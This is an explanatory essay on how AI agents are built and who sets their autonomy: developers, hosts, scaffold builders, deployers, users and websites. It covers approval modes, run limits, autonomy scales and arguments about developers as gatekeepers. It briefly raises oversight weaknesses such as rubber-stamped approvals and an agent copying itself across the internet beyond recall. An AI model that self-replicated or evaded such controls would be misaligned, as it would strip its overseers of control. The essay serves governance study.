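# Whether frontier developers or downstream builders decide how autonomous AI agents are

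## How a model becomes an agent, and who handles it on the way

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing an action, using a tool to carry it out and reacting to the result. People use agents to write and repair software, search the web, fill in forms and handle customers' requests. Nearly all agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to respond to input with more text. Ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, runs the model repeatedly and connects it to files, websites and other programs. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), defines an agent as the model plus the harness.

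The model and the scaffold are often made by different people. A handful of companies, the frontier developers, train the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Many more companies and hobbyists write scaffolds. Autonomy, meaning how far a deployed agent acts without a person choosing or approving its steps, depends on what both groups do and on the choices of several other parties.

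### The loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It keeps no memory between requests and cannot open a file or press a button. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness*, a 2026 paper on a standard way to describe scaffolds, identifies memory and tools as the minimum that turns a model into an agent. The scaffold supplies the memory, which carries information between requests, and the tools, which let the model act.

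An agent turns a model's text into actions through a convention called tool calling. Along with the user's goal, the scaffold sends the model a list of operations and the format for requesting each one. An operation might be running a command, reading a file or, in an example from OpenAI's guide for programmers, issuing a refund for a lost order. The model can then reply in prose or with a tool call, which is structured text that names one of the operations and fills in the details. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "the model never runs anything on its own", so another program has to read the request and carry it out.

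The documentation for Claude Code, a coding agent sold by Anthropic, gives an example of the loop. A programmer asks for a fix to the failing tests in auth.ts. The scaffold sends this request to the model with the list of tools. In the first turn, the model requests a test run, and the scaffold runs the tests and returns the output, which shows three failures. In the second, the model requests the contents of auth.ts and its test file, and the scaffold returns both. In the third, the model requests an edit to auth.ts and another test run, and this time all the tests pass. In the fourth, the model reports the fix without requesting a tool, which the scaffold treats as the signal to stop.

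The model, rather than the programmer, chose those commands one at a time, using each result to decide the next, which is the main difference between an agent and a script. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which sends the conversation so far with every request because the model would otherwise have no record of it. By the last turn of a job like this one, the request contains the test output, the contents of both files and the edit.

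Whoever writes the scaffold has a good deal of control over how long the loop runs. Anthropic's software lets a builder cap the number of turns or the money spent, and with a cap of two turns the job above would have ended before the edit. Without a cap, the loop runs until the model stops requesting tools. Default limits vary a lot between agents. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven agents, nearly all of them for coding. Google's Gemini CLI stops by default after 100 turns and an open-source agent named Hermes after 90 iterations, while two others, Pi and OpenCode, have no default limit.

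A builder can also set the scaffold to run some tools freely, block others, and ask a person for approval before running the rest. If the scaffold refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as text and, according to Anthropic, typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. So how much supervision a model gets, if any, can differ from one computer to another even when the model and the job are the same.

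Anthropic runs the code for a few tools, including web search, on its own servers. One request from an outside program can set off several searches before the program gets a reply, and for those steps the developer operates the loop as well as the model. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic involves tools that outside builders define and run themselves.

### ReAct

The pattern of alternating reasoning with action goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Princeton and Google. Its main experiments used an existing Google model, PaLM-540B, and changed only the prompt, adding one to six worked examples. In these examples, a written thought led to an action, the action to an observation, and the observation to the next thought. For factual questions, the model had three actions: search Wikipedia for a page, look up a phrase in it, and finish with an answer.

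At step *t*, the agent uses its context *c<sub>t</sub>*, the record of everything it has observed and done, to choose an action from a set *A*. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An element of *L*, called a thought, does not change the outside world or return an observation. It only extends the context the agent uses to choose its next action.

Combining reasoning with acting gave mixed results on questions and strong results on tasks. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, the combination reached 60.9% accuracy, against 56.3% for reasoning alone and 58.9% for acting alone. On HotpotQA, where a question takes several lookups, it scored slightly lower than reasoning alone, with 27.4% against 29.4%. In a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points, respectively.

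*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputed the explanation for those gains. In its experiments, success in tasks like the household game depended on how closely the examples in the prompt resembled the problem, and interleaving thought with action showed no benefit in itself. This is a serious objection to ReAct as an explanation of why the prompts worked, but a much weaker one to using the loop to build agents. Barbaste and colleagues find that most current agents are built on that loop. Developers have also moved part of the pattern from the prompt into training. Anthropic reports optimizing Claude on thousands of successful runs with Anthropic's standard tools, so that the model calls them more reliably than a builder's custom equivalents.

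### The supply chain

Several companies are usually involved between the chip that runs a model and the web page where an agent clicks a button. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service chatbot. One organization provides the model, another hosts it, a client company adds its own knowledge and safety filters, and the customer's messages also shape the result. An agent involves one more party, the owner of the systems it acts on.

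The chain starts with the owners of chips and data centers, who supply the computing power to train and run models and could refuse to rent it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) names Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as examples. In May 2026, SpaceX also agreed to give Anthropic the entire capacity of its Colossus 1 data center, which is more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia processors according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported a post by Elon Musk saying that SpaceX may reclaim the computers if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity". The press release had no such condition, and Euronews (2026) could not confirm that the contract has one. SpaceX seems to get more leverage from the short lease, which runs for 180 days and can then be cancelled at 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's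 *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. But reclaiming a data center takes capacity from all of the developer's customers at once, so it is hard to see how an owner could use this power to single out one agent with too many permissions.

The frontier developer supplies the trained model. It can withhold a model, deny someone an account, forbid certain uses in a contractual usage policy, or train the model to refuse some requests. Few companies are in this position. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, and nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. The index selects for large companies and popular products, so it is weaker evidence about what people run at home.

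The model host comes next. It runs the model on its computers and answers requests. Developers often host their own models, but cloud companies host them too, so *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management* (2025) lists creating a model and hosting it as separate roles. A host can close an account or limit how many requests it will answer.

Agent frameworks such as LangChain, AutoGen and CrewAI provide reusable code for building scaffolds. Their makers can leave out a feature or make approval prompts the default, but they have little control over a builder who writes the loop from scratch. Mini-SWE-Agent, one of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues studied, has a loop written from scratch in roughly 100 lines of code, and none of the eleven imports a general-purpose framework to run its agent. Outsiders have also been giving away complete scaffolds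 since AutoGPT in 2023.

The deployer is the organization or person that puts the agent to work. It sets the task and the permissions, which determine what the agent is technically able to do, such as read files, spend money, or change a live system. Many deployers use an agent platform sold by a cloud or business-software company. A deployer can withhold any permission or not use the agent at all. The user makes the specific request. The user may also be the deployer, like the programmer with the failing tests, or may be a customer who doesn't know what software is handling the request. Users can usually halt a run. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents they studied, but found none for four that act autonomously.

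(The vocabulary is not settled. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, give the name "deployer" to a company that adapts a model for a particular use, while the European Union's AI Act gives it to whoever uses the finished system.)

The websites and services that the agent acts on come last in the chain. They supply pages, accounts and transactions, and they can deny access. A site can publish a robots.txt file, which asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages, or it can block them. Both methods can fail with agents. Six of the 30 agents in the index identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser would, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically so that a site can verify where they came from. Perplexity, which makes the browser agent Comet, argues that an assistant fetching a page for a person works like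 a human assistant and need not follow robots.txt. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

One company can hold several of these positions. OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT Agent, writes the scaffold and runs the agent. HubSpot, which sells business software, builds its agents on OpenAI's models and leaves much of the configuration to its customers. When the roles are split like this, nobody controls the whole chain or knows everything relevant about the agent. Reed and colleagues point out that developers know their models' weaknesses but not how people will use them. Users know the purpose but may not know the weaknesses.

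### API access and open weights

How much say a developer keeps after release depends largely on how it releases the model. It can offer the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets outside software send requests over a network while the model stays on its provider's computers. The job with auth.ts takes four such requests. The provider computes every reply, so it has four chances to inspect what the scaffold sent and refuse to answer. If it closes the account halfway through, the agent stops. However, the provider receives only text, including a tool's description and the result it returned, and never sees the code that runs the tool.

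The other way to release a model is to publish its weights, the numbers that training produced. Anyone with strong enough hardware can download an open-weight model and run it. The loop is the same, except that no request goes back to the developer, who cannot watch the run, stop it or recall the copy. An independent host may offer an open-weight model through its own API. The host can refuse a customer, but the customer can use the same model through another host or run it on their own hardware.

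Switching a scaffold to a different model can be a small change. Bolin explains that the address to which Codex sends its requests is a setting, and that any host can receive them if it follows the same format. Three of the eleven agents in *Harness Engineering* use a common adapter that covers more than 100 models. Others are harder to switch, such as Claude Code, which depends on features particular to Claude. Even if a scaffold runs with a different model, it may not work as well.

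A few companies train the models behind most prominent agents, but others often control the loop, the tools, the permissions and the stopping rule. Because so few developers write the usage policies and control access to the models, it may be easier to restrain how autonomous agents become. But scaffolds, agent frameworks, cloud platforms and open-weight models may let others make that decision instead.

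## What a decision about autonomy consists of

OpenAI's Codex has one setting for what it can technically do and another for when it must ask a person. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* lists the ways to combine them. If a programmer chooses read-only access and turns approvals off, Codex never asks anyone, but it can't change any files. With full access and approvals off, it can change files across the machine and use the internet without asking. Nobody supervises Codex step by step in either case, but it can do far more damage with full access.

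How autonomous an agent is depends on several decisions: what the model can do, which permissions the agent gets, when a person must approve its actions, how long it may run, and whether it can start tasks or copies of itself. Different people can make each of these decisions.

### The five decisions

Capability is what the model can do with suitable tools and enough time. It comes largely from training. One common measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

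Permissions are the technical limits on what the agent can access or change. On a programmer's computer, Codex starts with no network access and can write only to the current project and temporary folders. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. Written rules are weaker, since an agent that has the password to a company's account can make payments even if company policy forbids them.

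Approval rules determine which actions must wait for someone to say yes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes several such rules for Claude Code. In Manual mode, the agent can read without asking but needs approval for most edits and commands. Another mode also lets it edit files without asking. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions instead of the user, so the agent has more autonomy than in Manual mode, although its actions are still checked. Codex has a similar option.

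The permitted length of a run, in steps, money or hours, differs from the time horizon, which measures how long a person would need for the tasks a model can complete. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares the two for Claude Opus 4.5. The evaluator METR estimated that the model could complete about half of tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In actual use, the median stretch of work in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than roughly 42 minutes. The gap exists partly because a model may finish a task much sooner than a person would, but also because Claude pauses to ask questions and users interrupt it.

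The last decision is whether an agent can begin work that nobody has just asked for, or start other agents. Anthropic lets users set up cloud tasks that start on a schedule, when another program requests them, or when a code repository changes. As of April 2026, these tasks ran without permission prompts. Claude also has tools to schedule tasks itself, and a session can hold up to 50 of them at a time. An agent can start work without the model taking any initiative. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines, a timer in the scaffold starts the agent.

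Whether an agent can start copies of itself depends partly on its permissions, because an agent that can run commands may be able to start a second agent with the same command a person would type. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) ranks handing authority to subordinate agents at the top of its scale, above acting alone. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends narrowing permissions as work passes down a chain of agents, and perhaps adding separate rules for which permissions an agent may pass on.

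### Capability, agency and authority

In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) grade each agent system at their employer, ExxonMobil, on two scales. One runs from C1 to C5 for what the system can do, and the other from A1 to A5 for how much autonomy the company allows it. The two grades can differ, just as a new employee may be able to sign a contract but still need a manager's approval.

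Two of the company's systems are given autonomy one level below their capability. The first finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and carry out the whole job (C4), but a person supervises it and approves consequential actions (A3), because a bad repair could corrupt other data. The second helps engineers review about 20,000 field reports a year. It can complete analytical tasks with tools (C3), but it only gives advice (A2), partly because nobody can undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. The company can raise or lower either system's autonomy without reassessing its capability.

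These examples are good evidence that a deployer can restrict an agent to less than it is capable of, but weak evidence of how often deployers do so, since both come from one company with a lot to lose from an accident.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends heavily on the available tools. In the paper's example, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background with nobody watching has low agency and high autonomy. An agent with many tools that keeps asking its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

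*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that whether anyone can undo an action depends on the action itself, not on who approved it. For example, a bank transfer is no easier to reverse if a manager approved it.

Authority is the right to set an agent's goal and to revoke or override it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) reserves the word "autonomous" for agents over which nobody retains that right. A self-driving car would not qualify, because its owner picks the destination and can override the trip. An agent that another agent built and then let go would qualify from its first step. This definition is useful for thinking about loss of control, but it classes almost every agent now on sale as not autonomous. An agent that works all night without approvals is highly autonomous in the usual sense, even though its owner still has full authority over it.

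### What the published scales measure

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. The scales for AI agents look similar, usually with five or six levels, but they measure different things.

Feng and colleagues grade an agent's autonomy by the role left to its user. The user is an operator at level 1, then a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and, at level 5, an observer. They illustrate the levels with one request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and keep the model, tools and computer the same at every level.

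At level 1, the user plans the work and reads the reports, while the agent suggests search terms and writes summaries on request. At level 2, the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over the agent's part. At level 3, the agent leads and asks for the user's views on its plan and sources. At level 4, the agent interrupts the user only for things like a password or a final sign-off. At level 5, the agent delivers a finished report, and along the way the user can only read the logs or shut it off. The example is a thought experiment rather than a product test, but it is a good argument that a builder can choose the level separately from the model.

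*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts the levels used for self-driving cars into a scale of autonomy for AI agents. The scale runs from A.0, where the system does only what its principal (the person or people directing it) dictates, to A.5, where it performs all tasks without oversight. The paper has separate scales for the complexity of an agent's goals, the range of its tasks, and its efficacy, meaning how much it can affect its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter.

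The extra scales are necessary to distinguish systems with the same autonomy level. AlphaGo, which plays Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools both get A.3 for autonomy. But AlphaGo gets 1 out of 5 for efficacy because it can affect only a board game, while Claude gets 3. The autonomy scale's wording is also ambiguous. At A.3, a system "can perform the majority of tasks independently", which could describe its skill or how much supervision it gets. Zheng and colleagues complain that existing scales often conflate the two.

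*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks autonomy by how much the model controls the program, rather than by what the user does. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At higher levels, the model chooses between branches, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides whether the loop continues. At the top level, which the paper calls full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code.

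This scale fits coding agents badly. Claude Code can write and run new code while a programmer approves every command, whereas an agent limited to five fixed tools can run for a week with nobody watching. Claude Code ranks higher if the only test is whether an agent can write and run new code. Mitchell and colleagues specify code "beyond predefined constraints", so a sandbox might bring a coding agent down a level, but the scale still doesn't account for approvals.

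They argue against full autonomy because they find that risks to people grow as people give up control, and they see no clear benefit in giving up all of it. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles on the way and people averted a disaster by checking other warning systems. This is a strong argument for keeping a human check on consequential actions, but it has little to do with whether a program writes its own code.

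The other two papers do not rule out the highest level of autonomy on their scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the agent's effects are contained and its abilities are well aligned and limited. Feng and colleagues think level 5 may be justified in a sealed environment, or where a user's intervention would demonstrably make the result worse.

Even the level numbers don't carry over from one scale to another. When Staufer and colleagues chose agents for their index, they treated Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's level 3 as equivalent to Feng and colleagues' level 2. At ExxonMobil, "A2" means that the agent only gives advice, but in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* it means that the agent acts after approval. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a scale from Morris and colleagues on which the AI is the "consultant" at level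 2, while on Feng and colleagues' scale the user is the consultant, at level 3. A policy that banned agents "above level 2" would mean little unless it named the scale.

### Hard cases

Knowing which model an agent uses isn't enough to tell how autonomous it is, because the same model can be deployed with equal capability but very different freedom to act. In a chat window, it has no tools, a person carries out whatever it suggests, and it stops after each reply. In an unattended loop, it may have a company's files, no requirement to get approval, a budget for the whole night and a timer that restarts it the next day. Mitchell and colleagues would put these two deployments at or near opposite ends of their scale. Anthropic likewise treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, shaped jointly by the model, the user and the product.

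The second case is an agent that asks before every action and a user who clicks "yes" without reading. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how the builder designed the agent, so this agent has little of it. In practice, it does exactly what it would have done with approvals off. They list this kind of rubber-stamping as an unsolved problem. It seems better to count an approval only if the user might have said no. The prompts are still worth something, because the agent waits at each one and the user could start reading at any time. But the difference is hard to see from outside. OpenAI lets organizations log whether an approval came from a user or from a setting, and neither entry shows whether anyone read the request. (Turning approvals off isn't the same as not paying attention, either: Anthropic found that experienced users did so more often and also interrupted more often.)

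A very capable agent with no permissions has little autonomy, because it can only write text for a person to read. It can still do harm through that person. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give the chat-only version of ChatGPT-3.5 an efficacy of 2 out of 5, because its answers can influence what people think and do. At ExxonMobil, an advice-only system relies on an engineer to catch bad recommendations, which again raises the problem of the user who doesn't read.

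Conversely, a weak agent with access to a bank account has a lot of autonomy if nobody has to approve its payments, and it will use that autonomy badly. Zheng and colleagues limit a system's autonomy according to its capability, so a system that can only help people make decisions should get no more than an advisory role. This is a sensible rule for a company to adopt, but it doesn't stop anyone with the login details from connecting a weak model to the account and leaving it running.

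The test that Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy also has trouble here, because it measures how much help an agent needs, which can be very different from how much supervision it has. An evaluator first runs the agent alone on a set of tasks, and the agent gets level 5 if it reaches the pass mark. Otherwise a helper steps in, doing more each round until the agent passes, and the amount of help determines the level. The weak agent would fail alone and get a low level, even though nobody is helping it with the real bank account.

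This case suggests that controlling access to the best models may not be enough to restrain autonomy. The dangerous choices were granting the permission and not requiring approval, and they were dangerous even with a mediocre model.

### Who can make each decision

Several parties can influence a single decision. Anthropic starts Claude Code in auto mode for individual and team subscribers, but in Manual mode for enterprise customers and for people who get the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Users can usually switch between modes. Their organization can disable auto mode, and Anthropic can turn it off temporarily from its servers. A company that builds on Anthropic's toolkit can write its own function to decide some approvals.

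The table covers a common arrangement in which an employee uses an agent that an outside company built on a closed model. "Sets" means a party can choose the outcome, within the limits others impose. "Limits" means it can rule some outcomes out, and "observes" means it can at most see some of the results. The table shows what each party can do about one decision at a time. It leaves out account closures and usage policies, which could stop or forbid almost anything.

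A developer can train a model to refuse certain tool calls or to stop and ask, and whoever runs the model can cap the number of requests, which limits long runs and large numbers of copies. But a request sent by a timer can look the same as one sent by a person. Builders, deployers and users can all limit capability by picking a weaker model. A website's limits, such as requiring a person to log in, apply only to its own pages. When a developer sells its own agent, the scaffold builder's column also applies to it. A customer talking to a company's chatbot has much less say than the employee here, and can often do little more than refuse a request or leave.

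| Decision | Frontier developer | Independent model host | Scaffold builder | Deployer | User | Website or service |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Sets | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits | Observes |
| Permissions | Limits | Limits | Sets | Sets | Sets | Limits |
| When a person must approve | Limits | Observes | Sets | Sets | Sets | Limits |
| How long it may run | Limits | Limits | Sets | Sets | Sets | Observes |
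| Whether it can start tasks | Observes | Observes | Sets | Sets | Sets | Observes |
| Whether it can start copies | Limits | Limits | Sets | Sets | Sets | Observes |

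## The argument that few developers make restraint easier

Outside its own products, a frontier developer can limit many of the choices that make an agent autonomous, but the only one it makes outright is what the model can do. The case for relying on developers anyway is that there are so few of them. Getting five companies to hold back looks a lot easier than getting thousands of builders and deployers to do it. The argument has five premises:

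1. Few companies train the most capable models. This would be false if a dozen companies were level at the top, or if a newcomer could get there in a few months.
2. Most capable agents depend on those models. This would be false if agents built on other models did comparable work, or if builders could switch to them without losing much.
3. The companies can detect and limit autonomous use. This would be false if requests from an unattended agent looked the same as requests from a supervised one, or if builders could easily get around the limits.
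4. The companies are willing to do so. This would be false if they dropped limits whenever customers asked or a rival went first.
5. Substitutes are too weak, or arrive too late, to undo the restraint. This would be false if someone whom every developer had refused could soon run an equally useful agent on an open-weight model.

If all five premises are true, a rule that a few companies adopt will restrain most of the powerful agents in use, including those whose builders would never have chosen the rule. Counting companies and products is a reasonable way to test premises 1 and 2. The other three need evidence about what a provider can see in its API traffic, what developers do when restraint costs them money, and how quickly open-weight models catch up.

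### How few companies there are

American companies have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, according to the research group Epoch AI, which combines benchmark results into a single capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The first five reasoning models to set a record on the index, beginning with o1-mini in September 2024, all came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

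So premise 1 looks true, but the number of companies depends on how far behind a company can be and still count. If no lag is allowed, there are two or three. If seven months is allowed, the group usually includes the best Chinese developer too. Many more companies could therefore be the source of a harm that last winter's models could cause than of one that requires today's best model, which only a few have.

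The leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs within Google and Meta) were together probably using less than half of the world's operational computing power for AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at 10% to 15%. In principle, that leaves enough chips for somebody else to train a frontier model, but a newcomer might well have to rent them from one of a few owners. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of AI computing power in late 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The top labs' share of use may also grow a lot within a few years, which would strengthen premise 1.

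### What the AI Agent Index counted

The AI Agent Index is the most systematic evidence on premise 2. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find 95 candidate agents and kept 30. To qualify, an agent had to work with little oversight, pursue a high-level goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change something outside the conversation and handle a range of tasks. It also needed some sign of importance, such as a developer worth at least $1 billion, and had to be a public product that someone with no programming skills could use. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from documents public by the end of 2025, without testing the agents themselves.

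The heavy reliance on GPT, Claude and Gemini is less surprising given the full list on the AI Agent Index's website. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI make ten of the 30 agents themselves. Another five come from Chinese companies that train models, and if those agents run on their makers' own models, at most 25 of the 30 depend on GPT, Claude or Gemini. The remaining fifteen, from companies such as Salesforce, SAP and Perplexity, are the informative ones, because their makers could have built on something else and most chose the same three model families.

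This is good evidence for premise 2 for prominent commercial products, but the Index leaves out agent frameworks, specialized agents such as coding-only tools, and agents that companies use internally. Its cutoff also came just before OpenClaw became popular in early 2026. Agents running inside a frontier developer surely depend on its models, but in that case the developer would have to restrain itself.

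Nine of the 30 agents, all of them business platforms, let customers choose among models from different developers, so they depend on those developers as a group rather than on any one of them. If one developer refuses a job, the customer can switch to another developer's model, so the restraint only works if the others refuse too.

A developer also doesn't necessarily restrain the agents that depend on it. HubSpot's agents support only OpenAI's models, which gives OpenAI about as much leverage over them as a supplier can have. The agents ask for approval by default, but a customer can set one to start when a database changes and run in the background without approvals. Staufer and colleagues put that setup at level 5, where the user only observes.

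Proponents also argue that having so few models makes evaluation simpler, because testers can focus on a handful. But the same concentration creates single points of failure. If an update makes one company's model less safe, every product built on that model gets the problem at once.

### Five actors or five hundred

A simple calculation underlies the intuition that restraint is easier with fewer actors. Suppose that each of *n* actors independently drops a limit with probability *p*. The probability that all of them keep it is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 2%, this probability is about 90% for five actors, just under 50% for 35, and about 0.004% for 500.

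Even with five companies, a limit isn't very safe if it has to last. If each company has a 2% chance of dropping it in any one year, the chance that all five keep it for five years is about 60%. A small *n* also doesn't make up for a large *p*. If *p* is 20% rather than 2%, all five keep the limit through even one round only a third of the time.

The actors aren't really independent. Developers watch each other, and a company that sees a rival win customers by dropping a limit has a reason to follow. This imitation doesn't change the chance that somebody drops a limit first, but it can turn one defection into five. The actors' decisions could also share a cause. If a single event, such as a new law or a panic among investors, determined for all of them at once whether they kept their limits, the chance that they all did would be 98% whether there were five or 500.

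The actors also differ. Among 500 builders there is probably at least one who never wanted the limit, and that makes the probability that all 500 will keep to it zero. An average *p* can therefore overstate the chance that everyone in a large, varied group will keep to the limit. Five companies, on the other hand, can at least see what the others are doing and make their own restraint conditional on it.

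### When one defector is enough

The formula gives the chance that every developer shows restraint, which matters only if one defector is enough to cause the harm. Public goods benefit everyone no matter who pays for them, and Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished summed goods from weakest-link goods. The amount of a summed good is the total of all contributions, *X* = Σ*x<sub>i</sub>*, while the amount of a weakest-link good is the smallest contribution, *X* = min *x<sub>i</sub>*. A sea wall around an island is a weakest-link good because the water comes in at the lowest stretch.

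Whether restraint by most developers is enough depends on the harm. One careless developer may be enough to release an agent that copies itself across the internet and can't be recalled. The harm from deleted files, mistaken purchases or spam adds up over many small cases. If four out of five companies required approval for payments, they would prevent most of the bad payments, assuming the companies are about the same size and people read what they approve.

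For harms that add up across companies, the number of companies hardly matters on average. If each company has a 2% chance (*p*) of dropping the limit, an expected 98% of the restraint survives whether it is divided among five companies or 500. The number of companies mainly affects how much the outcome varies. With five equal companies, usually none drops the limit, but occasionally one does, and a fifth of the market loses it at once. With 500, about ten drop it, which removes it from about 2% of the market.

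Having few developers helps mainly with weakest-link harms. But for these harms *n* has to include everyone able to cause them, so it rises above five once people can cause them with open-weight models. These models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026 on Epoch AI's general index, and by six to seven months in cybersecurity according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

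Experiments give some support for optimism about weakest-link cases. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) predicted that free riding, or leaving others to contribute, would be least common for weakest-link goods, where nobody else can make up for what one player withholds. Their experiments strongly confirmed this. But a developer that drops a limit gains customers right away and shares the harm with the rest of the world, so the result probably carries over only if developers expect to suffer much of the harm themselves.

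### The unilateralist's curse

Even well-meaning companies, not just greedy ones, could drop a limit on agents' autonomy. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which each member can take some action alone and wants to take it only if it serves the common good. The members estimate its value separately, with random errors. If the action is harmful, a larger group is more likely to include someone who overestimates its value enough to go ahead. One of the paper's examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia, which many people could have done. In 1859 a landowner who expected little harm from a few rabbits imported a dozen or two.

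In their model, the action has a true value *V*\*, and each member's estimate is *V*\* plus an error with cumulative distribution *F*. When *V*\* is negative, a member wrongly judges the action to be good with probability *p* = 1 − *F*(−*V*\*). The probability that at least one of *N* members does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>, which is one minus the earlier formula, except that *p* now comes from honest mistakes.

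Suppose that removing an approval requirement would do one unit of net harm, and that developers' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. Each developer then has about a 16% chance of thinking the removal is a good idea. With four developers, the chance that at least one thinks so is about 50%, and with five it is 58%. So five developers may still be too many, even if all of them mean well and each is usually right.

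Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, under which members of a group become less willing to act alone. They can talk it over, defer to the group, or require a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In one version of the model, a lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but each of two actors should wait for 0.54, and each of four for 1. To set the right threshold, an actor typically needs to know roughly how many others face the same choice. Frontier developers know roughly who the others are, but someone publishing a scaffold on the internet doesn't, so having few developers does seem to make restraint easier.

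*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the original paper, stresses that paper's concession that the historical record does not clearly support conformity. This is a fair objection to the principle as a general rule for life, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic. The arithmetic does, however, assume that errors are independent. Developers who read the same research and hire from the same small pool of people will tend to make the same mistakes, so they are less likely to disagree but more likely to all be wrong.

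The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block something good, as with vetoes in the United Nations Security Council. An agent may need a developer's model, a host's computers and a website owner's permission, so any one of these parties can stop it. The more such parties there are, the more likely it is that an overcautious one will block a useful agent.

### Developers as gatekeepers

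Lawyers have asked for decades when to make one party responsible for preventing another's misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation, as an accountant can by refusing to help a client commit fraud. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, quotes the four conditions that Kraakman set for imposing such a duty:

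- The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties can't deter it.
- Private incentives to act as a gatekeeper are missing or inadequate.
- Gatekeepers can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whatever alternatives the market offers them.
- Legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

The condition about reliable prevention covers most of the argument for placing restraint with the developers. It requires that agents need the developers' models (premise 2), that the developers be able and willing to refuse (premises 3 and 4), and that the people they refuse have no alternative (premise 5). The condition about detection belongs with premise 3 and adds that enforcement must be affordable. A developer that could enforce a limit only by paying people to read every request would not meet this condition.

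Premise 1 isn't on Kraakman's list. A thousand accountants could be effective gatekeepers if they all refused to help with fraud. But a government can supervise five companies more cheaply than a thousand, and a customer refused by one of the five has fewer others to try.

Kraakman's condition about private incentives is close to the opposite of premise 4. He was asking when the law should compel gatekeepers to act, and there is little need to compel companies that already restrain their customers. So if developers are unwilling, their unwillingness defeats the case for relying on voluntary restraint but may strengthen the case for a legal duty.

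None of the five premises corresponds to his first condition, which is a gap in the argument. Perhaps penalties for people who deploy agents carelessly would be enough. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) contends that gatekeeper liability is justified only where adding it to direct liability deters wrongdoing more cost-effectively than the alternatives, and that this is very hard to establish. The article is about corporate wrongdoing, but the same test applies to AI agents. The case for a gatekeeper is stronger when an agent is deployed by an anonymous hobbyist than when a bank carelessly gives one access to its customers' accounts, because the bank is easy to find and fine.

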